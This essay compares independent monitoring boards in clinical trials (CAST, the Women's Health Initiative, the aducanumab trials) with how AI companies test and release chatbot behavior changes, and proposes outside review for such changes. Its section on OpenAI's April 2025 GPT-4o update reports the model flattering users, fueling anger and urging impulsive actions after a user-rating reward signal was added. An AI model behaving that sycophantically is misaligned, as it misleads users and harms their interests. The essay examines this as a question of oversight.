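# Independent Monitoring Boards for Behavior Changes in Deployed AI

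## What a trial monitoring board does, and how a chatbot's behavior gets changed

An independent monitoring board is a group of outside experts who review the results of a clinical trial while it is running and advise whether it should continue, change or stop. Medical researchers also call it a data monitoring committee (DMC) or a data and safety monitoring board (DSMB). Such boards have existed in the United States since the 1960s, mostly for large trials in which some patients may die or come to serious harm.

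Companies that run AI chatbots also change what they give people, and they often try the change on a small group first. New training, a new feature, a replaced model or rewritten background instructions can each shift how a chatbot responds. Such a shift, called a behavior change, can reach hundreds of millions of people within a day or two. Nobody seems to have published a full design for a board like the medical one that would oversee behavior changes in consumer chatbots. Judging the idea therefore takes some knowledge of what the medical board does and how an AI company makes, tests and releases an update.

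### Why trials have boards

A clinical trial compares groups of patients, called arms. One arm might get a new drug and another a placebo. Someone has to watch for harm while the trial runs, and for many harms it is not enough to look at patients one at a time. If a patient develops Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a rare and severe skin reaction, doctors may be able to attribute it to the drug from that case alone. A heart attack in a trial of older people is much harder to interpret, because some older people have heart attacks anyway. To find out whether the drug is causing extra heart attacks, someone has to count them in each arm and compare. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives both examples in its draft guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024).

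Whoever makes that comparison learns which arm is doing better, and the people running the trial have a stake in the answer. The idea of giving the job to outsiders may have come from the University Group Diabetes Project, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, sponsored in the 1960s. The trial compared several diabetes drugs with a placebo, and the investigators hoped the drugs would reduce deaths. Early on, they noticed that more patients on one of the drugs were dying of cardiovascular causes. They had no statistical plan for this and no oversight group to consult, so their instinct was to bring in experts with no stake in the trial. Susan Ellenberg, who chaired the FDA working group that drafted the agency's guidance on monitoring boards, gave this account at an FDA public meeting (2001) and added that others might tell the origin differently.

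The formal proposal came in 1967 from a committee advising what was then the National Heart Institute on how to run clinical trials. Bernard Greenberg, a biostatistician at the University of North Carolina, led the committee. The Greenberg Report, as it is now called, recommended a formal group to review the accumulating data on safety, effectiveness and the conduct of the trial. The committee thought this monitoring was essential but that people close to a trial's design might not be objective. For years afterwards, the boards mostly served government-funded trials that aimed to prevent deaths or major illness such as heart attacks. Drug companies began using them more widely only in the 1990s.

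### How a board works

The sponsor (the company or agency that runs and pays for the trial) normally appoints the board, either directly or through a steering committee of the trial's leaders. (For a chatbot, the closest thing to a sponsor is the developer.) Because the board exists partly to check the people who appoint it, the FDA tries to compensate with advice on members' financial ties and prior opinions. The FDA accepts boards with as few as three members (*Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees*, 2006). Most boards consist of doctors from the relevant specialty and at least one biostatistician. A trial with unusually high risks may add a medical ethicist, and some boards include a lay member who has the disease or is a close relative of someone who does.

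Before the board sees any comparative results, it agrees on a charter with the sponsor. The charter sets the board's duties and membership, when it meets, who may attend, what data it receives and which recommendations it can make. It also lists the planned interim analyses, which are analyses of the comparative results before the trial ends. The charter should also include any stopping boundary, a threshold set in advance at which interim results are strong enough to consider stopping the trial.

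Either side can write the first draft of the charter, but when it is settled matters more than who writes it. If the board settled its procedures after seeing which arm was ahead, nobody could rule out that the results had influenced them. So the FDA wants the charter in place before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrolls. The FDA can also ask the sponsor for a copy.

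Meetings usually have two parts. In the open session, the board talks with the sponsor, the investigators and sometimes FDA staff about how fast patients are enrolling, how many have dropped out and whether the hospitals send in their data on time. Nobody discusses how the arms compare. In the closed session, only the board members and the statistician who prepared the analysis go through the unblinded data, meaning the results for each identified arm. The written report also has an open part and a closed part, and the sponsor gets only the open part. Replacing the names of the arms with "A" and "B" does not make the closed part safe to share, because the FDA treats coded results as unblinded too.

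The sponsor is deliberately kept from seeing the interim results. A company that knew its drug was falling behind might, even unintentionally, change how it ran the trial or analyzed the results. Not knowing also gives the sponsor more freedom to change the trial. If another research group publishes surprising results on a similar drug, the sponsor can change its own trial in response without anyone suspecting that it is trying to rescue a failing product.

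After the closed session, the board gives the sponsor its recommendation. Usually it recommends continuing, and its report can be a single sentence saying so. It can instead recommend a modification, such as excluding a group of patients who seem to be at special risk, lowering the dose, dropping an arm, or telling current participants about a newly discovered risk and asking for their consent again. It can also recommend pausing enrollment until a particular doubt is resolved, or stopping the trial because the treatment is doing harm, the treatment has clearly worked, or the trial no longer has a reasonable chance of showing that it works.

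To make these judgments, the board needs to see benefits as well as harms, because it cannot tell from side effects alone whether they are worth bearing. When the board recommends a change, the FDA advises it to disclose only the data the sponsor needs to decide, so that the rest stays confidential if the trial continues. The board should not itself redesign the trial once it has seen the unblinded data.

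How often a board meets depends on the trial. NIH institutes appointed the board for ICECAP, a trial of how long to cool patients after cardiac arrest. According to the trial's protocol, *Influence of Cooling duration on Efficacy in Cardiac Arrest Patients (ICECAP)*, the board meets at least once a year and may recommend stopping the trial at any time. The FDA considers annual meetings adequate for some trials, but thinks others need more frequent review or an extra meeting when a safety problem seems to be emerging.

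### Ethics boards, regulators and the law

A monitoring board is different from an ethics board, which in the United States is called an institutional review board (IRB). The ethics board decides beforehand whether a trial may go ahead, reading the protocol and consent form to judge whether the risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits. It keeps some responsibility during the trial but generally does not see results by arm. A trial at many hospitals may have many ethics boards, each responsible for the patients at one site, while a single monitoring board reviews the whole trial.

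The FDA, as the regulator, sets rules for trials, receives reports of serious and unexpected side effects, and decides whether a company may sell the product. It does not normally see the interim comparison, though it can ask for the board's meeting records and the underlying data once the trial is over. It also has legal powers over the sponsor, whereas the monitoring board can only make recommendations for the sponsor to accept or reject. For example, *Rationale and design of EXPLORE*, a heart trial protocol, says that the board may recommend modifying or stopping the study, but the trial's executive committee makes all final decisions on modifications. However, if a recommendation rests on a safety problem, the sponsor must investigate whether it has to report the finding to the FDA.

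US regulation rarely requires a monitoring board. Under a 1996 rule, the FDA requires one only for emergency research without informed consent, such as research on unconscious patients who need treatment before anyone can reach a relative. Ellenberg explained at the FDA meeting that the agency was giving up a fundamental protection by waiving consent and wanted others in its place. These included an independent monitoring board, consulting the community beforehand, and notifying the public.

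Outside that case, the pressure to have a board comes largely from funders. NIH requires one for multi-site trials that involve potential risk to participants, according to the policy of one of its institutes, the National Institute of Nursing Research (NINR). In its 2006 guidance, the FDA recommends a board for any controlled trial that compares rates of death or major illness. It advises against one for most other studies, because a board costs money and makes a trial more complicated.

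That guidance is now twenty years old. In the 2024 draft, the FDA writes that boards now monitor more trials of modest size and in a wider range of diseases, that some oversee a company's whole development program for a product, and that charters have grown longer. The FDA has not finalized the draft. In July 2026 its web page for the draft still carried a notice that it was neither final nor in effect, and in September the FDA still listed the 2006 document as the final one. No final version appears in the FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which lists the drug guidances issued in 2026, through October 20. Both documents are nonbinding recommendations, except where they cite a regulation.

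On November 2, 2026, NIH also proposed extending its monitoring requirements from clinical trials to all the clinical research it supports, including behavioral studies. Almost two thirds of its clinical research portfolio is studies other than trials, according to *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy*, a summary from CITI Program, which trains researchers in ethics and compliance. Each study would need an approved monitoring plan proportionate to its risks. NIH is taking comments until January 6, 2027.

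None of these rules covers ordinary updates to consumer chatbots. For those updates, the developer decides what to test, who sees the results and when to launch.

### How OpenAI updates ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company normally changes ChatGPT's behavior and what failed in an update that April. It is one of the fuller public descriptions of that process, and OpenAI published it because the update went wrong.

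OpenAI starts from a pre-trained model, which has learned to predict text by training on a very large collection of writing. In the next stage, called post-training, the company first fine-tunes the model on examples of ideal responses, some written by people and some by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the training process makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

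A reward signal is a score that stands for something the company wants. OpenAI considers whether answers are correct, whether they are helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. It also decides how much each signal counts. These choices shape how the finished model behaves, and OpenAI says that finding the right set of signals is difficult and that each one "has its quirks."

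OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and over the following year released five major updates focused on its personality and helpfulness. For each update, staff typically test many small changes separately, combine them into a single model and evaluate the result.

The evaluation has several parts. Offline evaluations are sets of test questions that measure things like math, coding, chat performance and personality without involving users. Safety evaluations can block a launch, but in early 2025 they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and the model's answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, though more to track overall progress than to decide on a particular launch. The most capable models get further tests for severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Experienced staff also spend a good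 deal of time talking to each new model, in sessions the company calls "vibe checks," to catch what the automated tests miss.

The next step is an A/B test, a randomized comparison in which some users get the new version of a product and others keep the old one. OpenAI gives the new model to a small number of users and looks at aggregate data on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side responses, and patterns of use. This step is the most like a clinical trial, since it has two arms and accumulating results. But in a drug trial outsiders study the comparison while the sponsor stays blind, whereas OpenAI studied the comparison itself and showed outsiders none of the results.

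### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The April update combined several changes that OpenAI hoped would make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer a response because it agrees with them.

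Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model, but nothing in the launch process specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers there were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not yet become part of the pre-launch checks. The expert testers came closest to catching the problem. Some reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but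 they did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in its tone and style.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few subjective impressions. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By OpenAI's account, the new model flattered people, validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first and shorter of OpenAI's statements. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the background instructions that the model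 receives along with a user's messages. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday, April 28, they started a full rollback to an earlier version of the model. It took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Some users may therefore have had the new model for up to five days, the last two with the modified instructions.

OpenAI had not told users the change was coming because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle, and it admits that its release notes contained too little information. This faintly resembles research on people who have not consented, the one case in which the FDA requires a monitoring board. The comparison is limited, since those patients are in immediate danger of death and cannot leave.

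In response, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, such as hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good. It said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to the launch process and would give hands-on testing more weight. It would release some updates first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase, and would announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations. In the shorter statement, OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback and said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

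These reforms respond fairly directly to what failed, but they leave the decision entirely inside the company. Volunteers in an alpha phase can complain, but OpenAI did not offer outsiders access to the A/B results or a formal say in the launch. The account of the decision also comes from OpenAI. The company did not publish the A/B figures, the number of testers who had doubts, or exactly what they wrote in either statement, so outsiders can't easily tell how close the decision was.

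A monitoring board at OpenAI that April would have needed the data, the time and the power to change the company's decision. From OpenAI's A/B figures alone, it would have seen that users liked the new model. OpenAI concedes that those tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail, so the board would have needed other measurements, or at least the testers' misgivings and a readiness to act on them. The rollout took two days, so a board that meets once a year would have missed it. The FDA already cautions that a board may have no meaningful effect on a trial that ends quickly, and suggests building in pauses so that members can review the data before more people enroll. A board on the medical model could only have advised OpenAI to wait, and the company had already launched despite a vague warning from its own testers. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have listened to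 outsiders, or whether anyone would have found out if it had not.

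## What monitoring boards in medicine have caught and missed

A monitoring board's central task is to judge whether and when a trial should stop. Waiting too long exposes more patients to a harmful treatment, but acting on a handful of early results may end the trial of a good drug or endorse one that does not work. In two well-known trials, boards found that a treatment many doctors trusted was doing harm. In a third case, a board followed its statistical rule and recommended ending two trials of an Alzheimer's drug. The FDA later approved the drug based partly on those trials.

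### The heart drugs that raised deaths

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers, are about four times as likely to die as survivors who don't. By the 1980s doctors had two drugs, encainide and flecainide, that suppressed the extra beats very well, and regulators had approved both for serious rhythm disorders. Many doctors assumed that fewer extra beats would mean fewer sudden deaths, so they began giving the drugs to heart attack survivors, although earlier trials had not shown that drugs of this kind saved lives.

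The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), part of NIH, sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test the assumption. DeMets and Friedman describe the design in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. Patients first tried one or more of three drugs, the third being moricizine. Only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to the drug that had worked for them or a matching placebo. The investigators planned to enroll 4,400 people, enough for a 90% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in sudden deaths.

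The board first met in March 1987, three months before enrollment began. The investigators had planned to test only for benefit. The board asked for stronger evidence of benefit than they had proposed and added a stopping boundary for harm. It called this boundary "advisory" because it did not want to be bound by a number. According to DeMets and Friedman, the members did not expect the boundary to matter.

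In September 1988 the board saw its first comparative results, on 1,147 patients. Three of the 576 patients on "Drug X" had died suddenly, as had 19 of the 571 on "Drug Y." The board had chosen to see coded results to stay objective, and it did not ask for the key, though it could have at any time. The 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number the investigators expected by the end of the trial, which was meant to measure the effects of long-term use. The board made no recommendation and planned to meet again in six months.

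Meanwhile, the center that managed the trial's data made its own monthly count. In late January 1989 it told NHLBI that the gap had widened, and on February 13 NHLBI staff saw the unblinded data. The board saw the data on a conference call on March 2. Under the FDA's current advice, the sponsor would not have seen them first. The board asked the center to check that nobody had mixed up the treatment codes and to search the clinics for unreported deaths. It met again in mid-April, when the trial had recorded only 15% of the expected events, and recommended stopping encainide and flecainide. NHLBI heard the same day and the investigators the next day. Because many patients outside the trial were taking the drugs, the public heard soon afterwards.

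The investigators published the figures that August in *Preliminary report* (1989). Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5.

The board's decision to wait in September was defensible, although patients kept taking the drugs for seven more months. The count at the time, 3 deaths against 19, had crossed the advisory boundary, but some clinics had been slow to report. Adding the missing deaths changed the September count to 10 against 22, which would not have crossed it. Early differences also sometimes fade, as one did in a trial of the cholesterol drug clofibrate.

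Doctors treating patients one at a time could hardly have discovered the problem, because a sudden death soon after a heart attack is unsurprising. Heart tracings didn't reveal it either. Doctors trusted them as a measure of whether a drug was working, and by that measure everyone in the main trial had responded well to a drug, yet the drugs increased deaths among them.

Researchers call such a measure a surrogate because it stands in for the outcome they care about. A board that saw only the heart tracings would have reported that CAST was going well. The thumbs-up ratings behind OpenAI's April 2025 update were also a surrogate, and a board that sees only user ratings could make the same mistake.

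The trial continued with moricizine alone. In the first trial, everyone took an active drug during the opening test period, so nobody could tell whether the deaths in those weeks were unusual. Because of the board's experience with this problem, half the patients in the second trial started on placebo for two weeks. By April 1991, 12 patients on moricizine and 3 on placebo had died suddenly in this period. The difference did not cross the boundary for harm, and the board voted to continue for three months. By July the count was 15 to 3, the chance that the main trial would show a benefit had dropped below 10%, and the board recommended stopping. Without the added placebo group, the trial would probably have missed a danger that appeared within two weeks of the first dose.

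### The hormone trial

The monitoring board for the Women's Health Initiative (WHI) worked more slowly, on harms that were much smaller for each person. In the early 1990s, observational studies suggested that women who took hormones after menopause had 40% to 50% less heart disease. These studies compared women who had chosen hormones with women who had not, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

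NHLBI sponsored a randomized trial to find out. It enrolled 16,608 women aged 50 to 79, of whom 8,506 took a daily tablet of estrogen and progestin and 8,102 took a placebo. The researchers hoped to show that the hormones reduced coronary heart disease, and the main harm they feared was breast cancer. They planned to follow the women for an average of eight and a half years.

The board had to decide beforehand what to do if the hormones prevented some diseases and caused others. *Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) describes an unusual exercise that helped. The trial's statisticians and NIH staff invented several sets of interim results, as they might look with about two thirds of the data in. For each set, board members said whether they would stop the trial, continue it or be unable to decide.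 Their answers showed how much weight they gave to each disease and let them see where they disagreed before real results could sway them.

The exercise led to a "global index" of benefit and risk. For each woman, it recorded the time to the first serious event on a list: coronary heart disease, breast cancer, stroke, a blood clot in the lung, endometrial or colorectal cancer, hip fracture, or death from another cause. The planners had considered weighting the diseases by their burden, but found the weights too hard to choose. A hip fracture therefore counted as much as a stroke. That is crude, but because they fixed the list in advance, nobody could later pick the diseases that suited a conclusion.

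Under the plan, the board would consider stopping the trial for harm only if one disease crossed its own boundary and the global index also pointed towards overall harm. The plan required less evidence for harm than for benefit because the volunteers were mostly healthy and the researchers did not want to expose them to much risk.

The plan's designers expected hormones to take years to have their full effect, so they treated early differences as probably due to chance. Their main statistic gave almost no weight to events just after a woman joined, and gave full weight to heart disease only after three years and to cancer only after ten. But the heart problems came early, with 43 women on hormones developing coronary heart disease in the first year, compared with 23 on placebo. After another hormone trial reported a similar early rise in 1998, the board asked for a second set of statistics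 that counted all events equally.

By early 2000 the signs of harm to the heart and blood vessels were strong, but no single disease had crossed its boundary. In 2000 and again in 2001, the board had the investigators tell participants, without giving figures, that heart attacks, strokes and blood clots had increased and that the board still recommended continuing. Board members Wittes, Barrett-Connor and colleagues (2007) write in *Monitoring the randomized trials of the Women's Health Initiative* that the board deliberated for several years over this unexpected signal.

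The breast cancer results were decisive. In early April 2002 the statisticians found that the difference in breast cancer between the arms had crossed its boundary. They measured the difference as a Z-score, where zero means no difference and, in this trial, more negative scores meant stronger evidence of harm. The boundary was −2.32 and the score was −3.19. The global index also pointed towards harm. The board was not due to meet for about eight weeks, so the statisticians repeated the analysis with two more months of data. The breast cancer score weakened to −2.92 but was still past the boundary.

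On May 31 the board unanimously recommended stopping the trial about three years early. The director of NHLBI, who was at the meeting, accepted the recommendation. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) reported the results in July.

| Outcome | Hormones (8,506 women) | Placebo (8,102 women) | Hazard ratio | Difference per 10,000 women per year |
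|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 164 | 122 | 1.29 | 7 more |
| Stroke | 127 | 85 | 1.41 | 8 more |
| Blood clot in the lung | 70 | 31 | 2.13 | 8 more |
| Invasive breast cancer | 166 | 124 | 1.26 | 8 more |
| Colorectal cancer | 45 | 67 | 0.63 | 6 fewer |
| Hip fracture | 44 | 62 | 0.66 | 5 fewer |
| Global index | 751 | 623 | 1.15 | 19 more |

(A hazard ratio above 1 means that the event happened at a higher rate in the hormone arm.)

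No doctor could notice eight extra breast cancers among 10,000 patients in a year. But in a population the size of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, 19 extra serious events per 10,000 people per year would come to 950,000 a year. That figure illustrates scale and is not an estimate of harm from ChatGPT. Companies might need large comparisons to find harms that are this rare for each user.

The hormone result drew criticism for years. The published 95% confidence interval for breast cancer, calculated with simpler methods than the board had used, was 1.00 to 1.59. The lower limit of 1.00 means no effect, and some doctors doubted the finding. Anderson and colleagues had chosen the simpler figures for clarity and caution, but they concede that publishing them allowed those doubts.

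The decision was harder still in a sister trial of estrogen alone, which enrolled 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy. In November 2003 strokes were close to the boundary for harm but had not crossed it, and the global index was balanced. The board could not agree on whether to continue the trial. NHLBI convened a separate committee to review the results and stopped the trial in February 2004 because of the strokes and the lack of any benefit to the heart. Even a careful plan can leave a board undecided, and then someone else has to decide.

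### The Alzheimer's trials that stopped in 2019

A board can also recommend stopping a trial that seems bound to fail, which statisticians call stopping for futility. This spares patients the risks and burdens of a useless treatment, but it can end the trial of one that works.

In 2015 the drug company Biogen began EMERGE and ENGAGE, two identical trials of aducanumab. The drug is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. EMERGE included 1,638 people and ENGAGE 1,647. Each trial compared a low dose and a high dose with a placebo, and measured decline after 78 weeks on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning.

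Biogen planned one futility analysis, for when about half the patients had been enrolled long enough to finish. The analysis used conditional power, the probability that a trial will end in a statistically significant success, given the results so far and an assumption about the results still to come. If conditional power was below 20% for every dose in both trials, the board could recommend ending them. The statisticians assumed that the drug would have the same effect in both trials from then on, and estimated that effect from the pooled interim data.

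By December 2018, patients on the high dose had declined 18% less than patients on placebo in the EMERGE trial, but 15% more in the ENGAGE trial. Pooling the results nearly canceled the benefit, and conditional power for the high dose was 12% in EMERGE and 0% in ENGAGE. The board recommended ending the trials, and Biogen stopped both in March 2019.

Biogen then analyzed all the data collected up to the day before the announcement, which added 65% more observations. Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues (2022), in *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer’s Disease*, report that high-dose patients in EMERGE declined 22% less than placebo patients, a statistically significant difference, while high-dose patients in ENGAGE declined 2% more. Statisticians recalculated conditional power at the time of the stop using each trial's own results and got 59% for EMERGE and 0%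 for ENGAGE, figures that would not have met the rule for stopping the trials.

Most of these researchers worked for Biogen, which had an interest in showing that the stop was a mistake. But in *Challenges in Implementing Futility Schemes, with Reference to Aducanumab* (2023), Paul Gallo and Satrajit Roychoudhury, two statisticians who take no position on whether the drug works, find much the same weakness in the rule. They calculate that if a drug works as well as hoped in both trials, each trial has a 4.6% chance of falling below the 20% threshold by bad luck. If the drug works in one trial and does nothing in the other, that chance rises to 17% for the trial where it works.

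Partway through, Biogen also raised the target dose for people with a particular gene variant, who made up about two thirds of the participants. The change affected more patients in EMERGE, where enrollment had run behind. Early patients' results were therefore a poor guide to later patients' results, but the calculation assumed that the drug's effect would stay constant.

None of this resulted from a lack of independence. An outside firm ran the unblinded analysis, and a board of Alzheimer's specialists and statisticians reviewed it. The board had also been able to review the method in advance. Gallo and Roychoudhury argue that a board should treat a threshold as a sign that stopping might be appropriate, and should remain free to decide otherwise. This board could have treated the disagreement between the trials as a reason to gather more data and look again.

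Whether the early stop was the wrong call depends partly on whether aducanumab works. That was never settled, and the early stop left both sides with less evidence. The FDA told Biogen in June 2019 that it would have been better not to declare futility, and in June 2021 it approved the drug. It did so against the advice of its statistics office and its outside experts, who voted 10 to 0 against with one abstention, according to Emerson (2022), in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab in Alzheimer’s Disease*. The experts warned that the good result in EMERGE might not be real and wanted another trial, as Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* reported. Biogen began another trial but abandoned the drug in 2024 before finishing the trial.

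### Stopping because a treatment works

Boards sometimes stop a trial because the treatment looks so good that it seems wrong to keep giving people a placebo. In an early example, a board recommended ending a trial of the beta-blocker propranolol in 3,837 heart attack survivors nine months early because the drug clearly reduced deaths. Friedman, DeMets and Hardy note in *Data and Safety Monitoring in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial* that the board considered both the statistics and what participants had read in the consent form.

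Interim results can vary widely by chance. Gallo and Roychoudhury give the example of a trial designed to detect a difference of 10 units. Halfway through, the 95% confidence interval is still about 17 units wide, so a measured difference of 5 could mean anything from slight harm to a benefit larger than 10 units. If a board stops a trial whenever the measured benefit is very large, it will tend to stop when chance has inflated the benefit, and the published result will make the treatment look better than it is.

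Dirk Bassler and colleagues tried to measure the exaggeration in a 2010 JAMA paper. They compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that addressed the same questions but had not stopped early. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. For example, if the completed trials showed a treatment cutting risk by 20%, the stopped trials would typically show a cut of about 43%. The gap was widest in trials that recorded few events.

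Other statisticians objected that the comparison was unfair. When several trials test the same treatment, the ones with lucky early results stop and the ones with unlucky results continue, so the completed trials may understate the benefit and make the exaggeration in the stopped trials look bigger than it is. The critics doubted that the typical error was as large as Bassler and colleagues found, though they did not deny that a small trial that stops early can mislead. They also worried that boards would respond by leaving patients on an inferior treatment for too long.

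A developer that ends an A/B test as soon as users seem to prefer the new model similarly risks launching the update based on one good week of results.

### How much do boards themselves contribute?

CAST and the hormone trial are good evidence that a randomized comparison can expose harms that nobody would see in individual cases. They are weaker evidence for the value of boards, because in both trials the statisticians at the data center noticed the decisive change first and told NHLBI before they told the board. A conscientious sponsor with the same data might have stopped either trial without a board.

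The boards did contribute in other ways. CAST's board asked for a harm boundary when the investigators had planned to look only for benefit. The hormone trial's board asked for statistics that properly showed early harm, and it made sure that participants heard about the risk. These are real improvements, but nobody can say how many lives they saved. To measure that, researchers would have to randomly assign boards to some trials and not others, which no one has done. The trials that become case studies are also the dramatic ones, so a board that failed to notice something may have left no record of it.

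Research on boards in general mostly describes how they operate. The British DAMOCLES project reviewed the literature, surveyed trials and interviewed experienced board members, and in 2005 it proposed a standard charter. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, a partnership founded by Duke University and the FDA, later ran a survey and focus groups on board practice. A new board can learn from this work how others organize themselves, but not how many patients would have come to harm without them.

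### What the successful boards had to work with

Both successful boards had a control arm throughout the main trial. An A/B test also gives a developer a control arm, but only while some users still have the old version. Once OpenAI finished its April 2025 rollout, it had no group left on the old model to compare with.

The boards were also counting events that are hard to dispute, most clearly deaths. In the hormone trial, the local doctors who classified events did not know which treatment a woman had taken, and they agreed with a central review on 98% of breast cancers, though only on 84% of heart attacks. In the aducanumab trials, the main outcome was a clinician's rating based on interviews, and the disputed difference was small. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* gives the average decline in EMERGE as 1.74 points on placebo and 1.35 on the drug. Sycophancy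 is closer to the Alzheimer's case, since somebody has to judge whether an answer was flattery or deserved praise. A chatbot may also contribute to events that are harder to dispute, such as suicides or hospital admissions, but the developer often won't hear of them.

Complete data also mattered. Researchers in the hormone trial contacted each woman every six months, and when the trial stopped, they knew for 96.5% of the women whether they were still alive. About 40% had quit taking their tablets at some point, but the researchers kept following them. In CAST, a few late reports nearly led to a wrong conclusion. A chatbot company usually sees only what happens inside the product. If someone stops using it after a bad experience or because a relative intervenes, they drop out of the data, which may make the new version look better.

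Finally, the sponsor accepted the advice. In both trials the sponsor was a government institute with no product to sell. Biogen, a company, also complied, but its board was telling it to stop spending money on a drug that seemed to be failing. Advice to withdraw an AI update that users liked would be much less welcome to a developer, and financial ties could make a board reluctant to give it. Critics raised that concern about a trial of the painkiller Vioxx.

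## Which changes a board would review, and how quickly

The monitoring board of a clinical trial has a clearly defined task. The trial has one protocol, the treatment changes only by formal amendment, and the trial eventually ends. A chatbot has no set end point, and its developer can rewrite the system prompt or add a feature at any time, even between major updates. A board that had to approve every change would delay routine repairs or soon start approving changes without reading them. If it reviewed only the biggest changes, it might have skipped OpenAI's April 2025 update, because the company expected the effect to be subtle.

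A board therefore needs a rule for which changes it reviews, and another for how long the developer has to wait.

### Reviewing experiments

*Consumer Subject Review Boards*, by the law professor Ryan Calo (2013), was an early proposal for reviewing what technology companies do to their users, and it focused on experiments. Calo noted that university researchers must justify an experiment on people to an ethics board before running it, but companies that run the same kind of experiment on thousands of customers don't have to.

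As a thought experiment, Calo suggested that each company doing large-scale consumer research set up a small committee of its own employees, with training in fields such as law and engineering. He did not want to send companies to university ethics boards because companies have to move fast and protect trade secrets. The committee would follow rules fixed beforehand, fast-tracking projects clearly intended to benefit consumers and looking harder at others, such as a study of how long moviegoers will sit through commercials before they demand a refund. Calo thought companies might avoid some scandals this way and might even earn some legal protection from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, though he expected some of them to game the system.

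This committee would be closer to an ethics board than to a monitoring board, because its members would work for the company and would judge a project before it starts instead of monitoring its results. The fast track is a particular problem for chatbots. OpenAI clearly intended its April 2025 update to benefit users, so a committee following Calo's rule might have fast-tracked it.

Naomi Shiffman's *Tools for Platform Research* (2023) also drew on medicine, proposing that social media companies share user data with outside researchers by the methods health agencies and insurers already use for patient records. Medicare, the US government's health insurance program for older people, lets approved researchers work on its records inside a secure data center. The insurer UnitedHealth offers researchers about a dozen preset views of its claims data, and a statistical expert checks the privacy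 risk if they want to combine those views with something else. Shiffman worked for the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions, but her proposal covered access to data and did not include a board to review experiments. She also notes that shared records cannot answer many of the questions researchers care about. Learning whether a feature causes a behavior usually requires an experiment on the platform, and researchers need the company as a partner to run one.

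### The A/B illusion

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer raised a difficulty for anyone who wants to police experiments. She and Christopher Chabris had written a newspaper article about the anger at Facebook, which had altered how much emotional content more than half a million users saw and then published the results. *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* defends their argument with the example of a chief executive who wants her employees to save more for retirement and suspects that a letter telling them what colleagues of the same age save would help. If she sends that letter to everyone, few people will object, although it may backfire and she will never find out. If she sends it to a random half of the staff to find out whether it works, and a letter without the information to the rest, people feel that she has experimented on them. Meyer thinks that if either letter would have been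 acceptable for everyone, giving each to half the staff is no worse. She calls the feeling that it is worse the A/B illusion.

Her argument covers only low-risk tests of how a practice affects the people who have to live with it. When Calo objected on Twitter that firms sometimes experiment to extract money from customers, she answered that her argument did not cover such cases. She has also repeatedly supported group review beforehand when researchers don't ask for consent, and she sees an advantage in having members from outside the institution.

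Still, her argument exposes a flaw in any board that reviews only experiments. A developer would need to submit to review if it tried a new model on 1% of its users, but not if it launched the model to everyone at once. Developers would then have a reason to skip the trial, even though a full launch exposes more people and they learn less from it.

The remedy is to have the change trigger a review, rather than the experiment. The board would review a new version whenever people are about to get it, whether it is going to 1% of users in an A/B test or to all of them. The developer then couldn't avoid review by skipping the test, and the board could treat an untested launch as a reason for closer review. The board would also review experiments that never lead to a launch, since the people in them still get a changed product.

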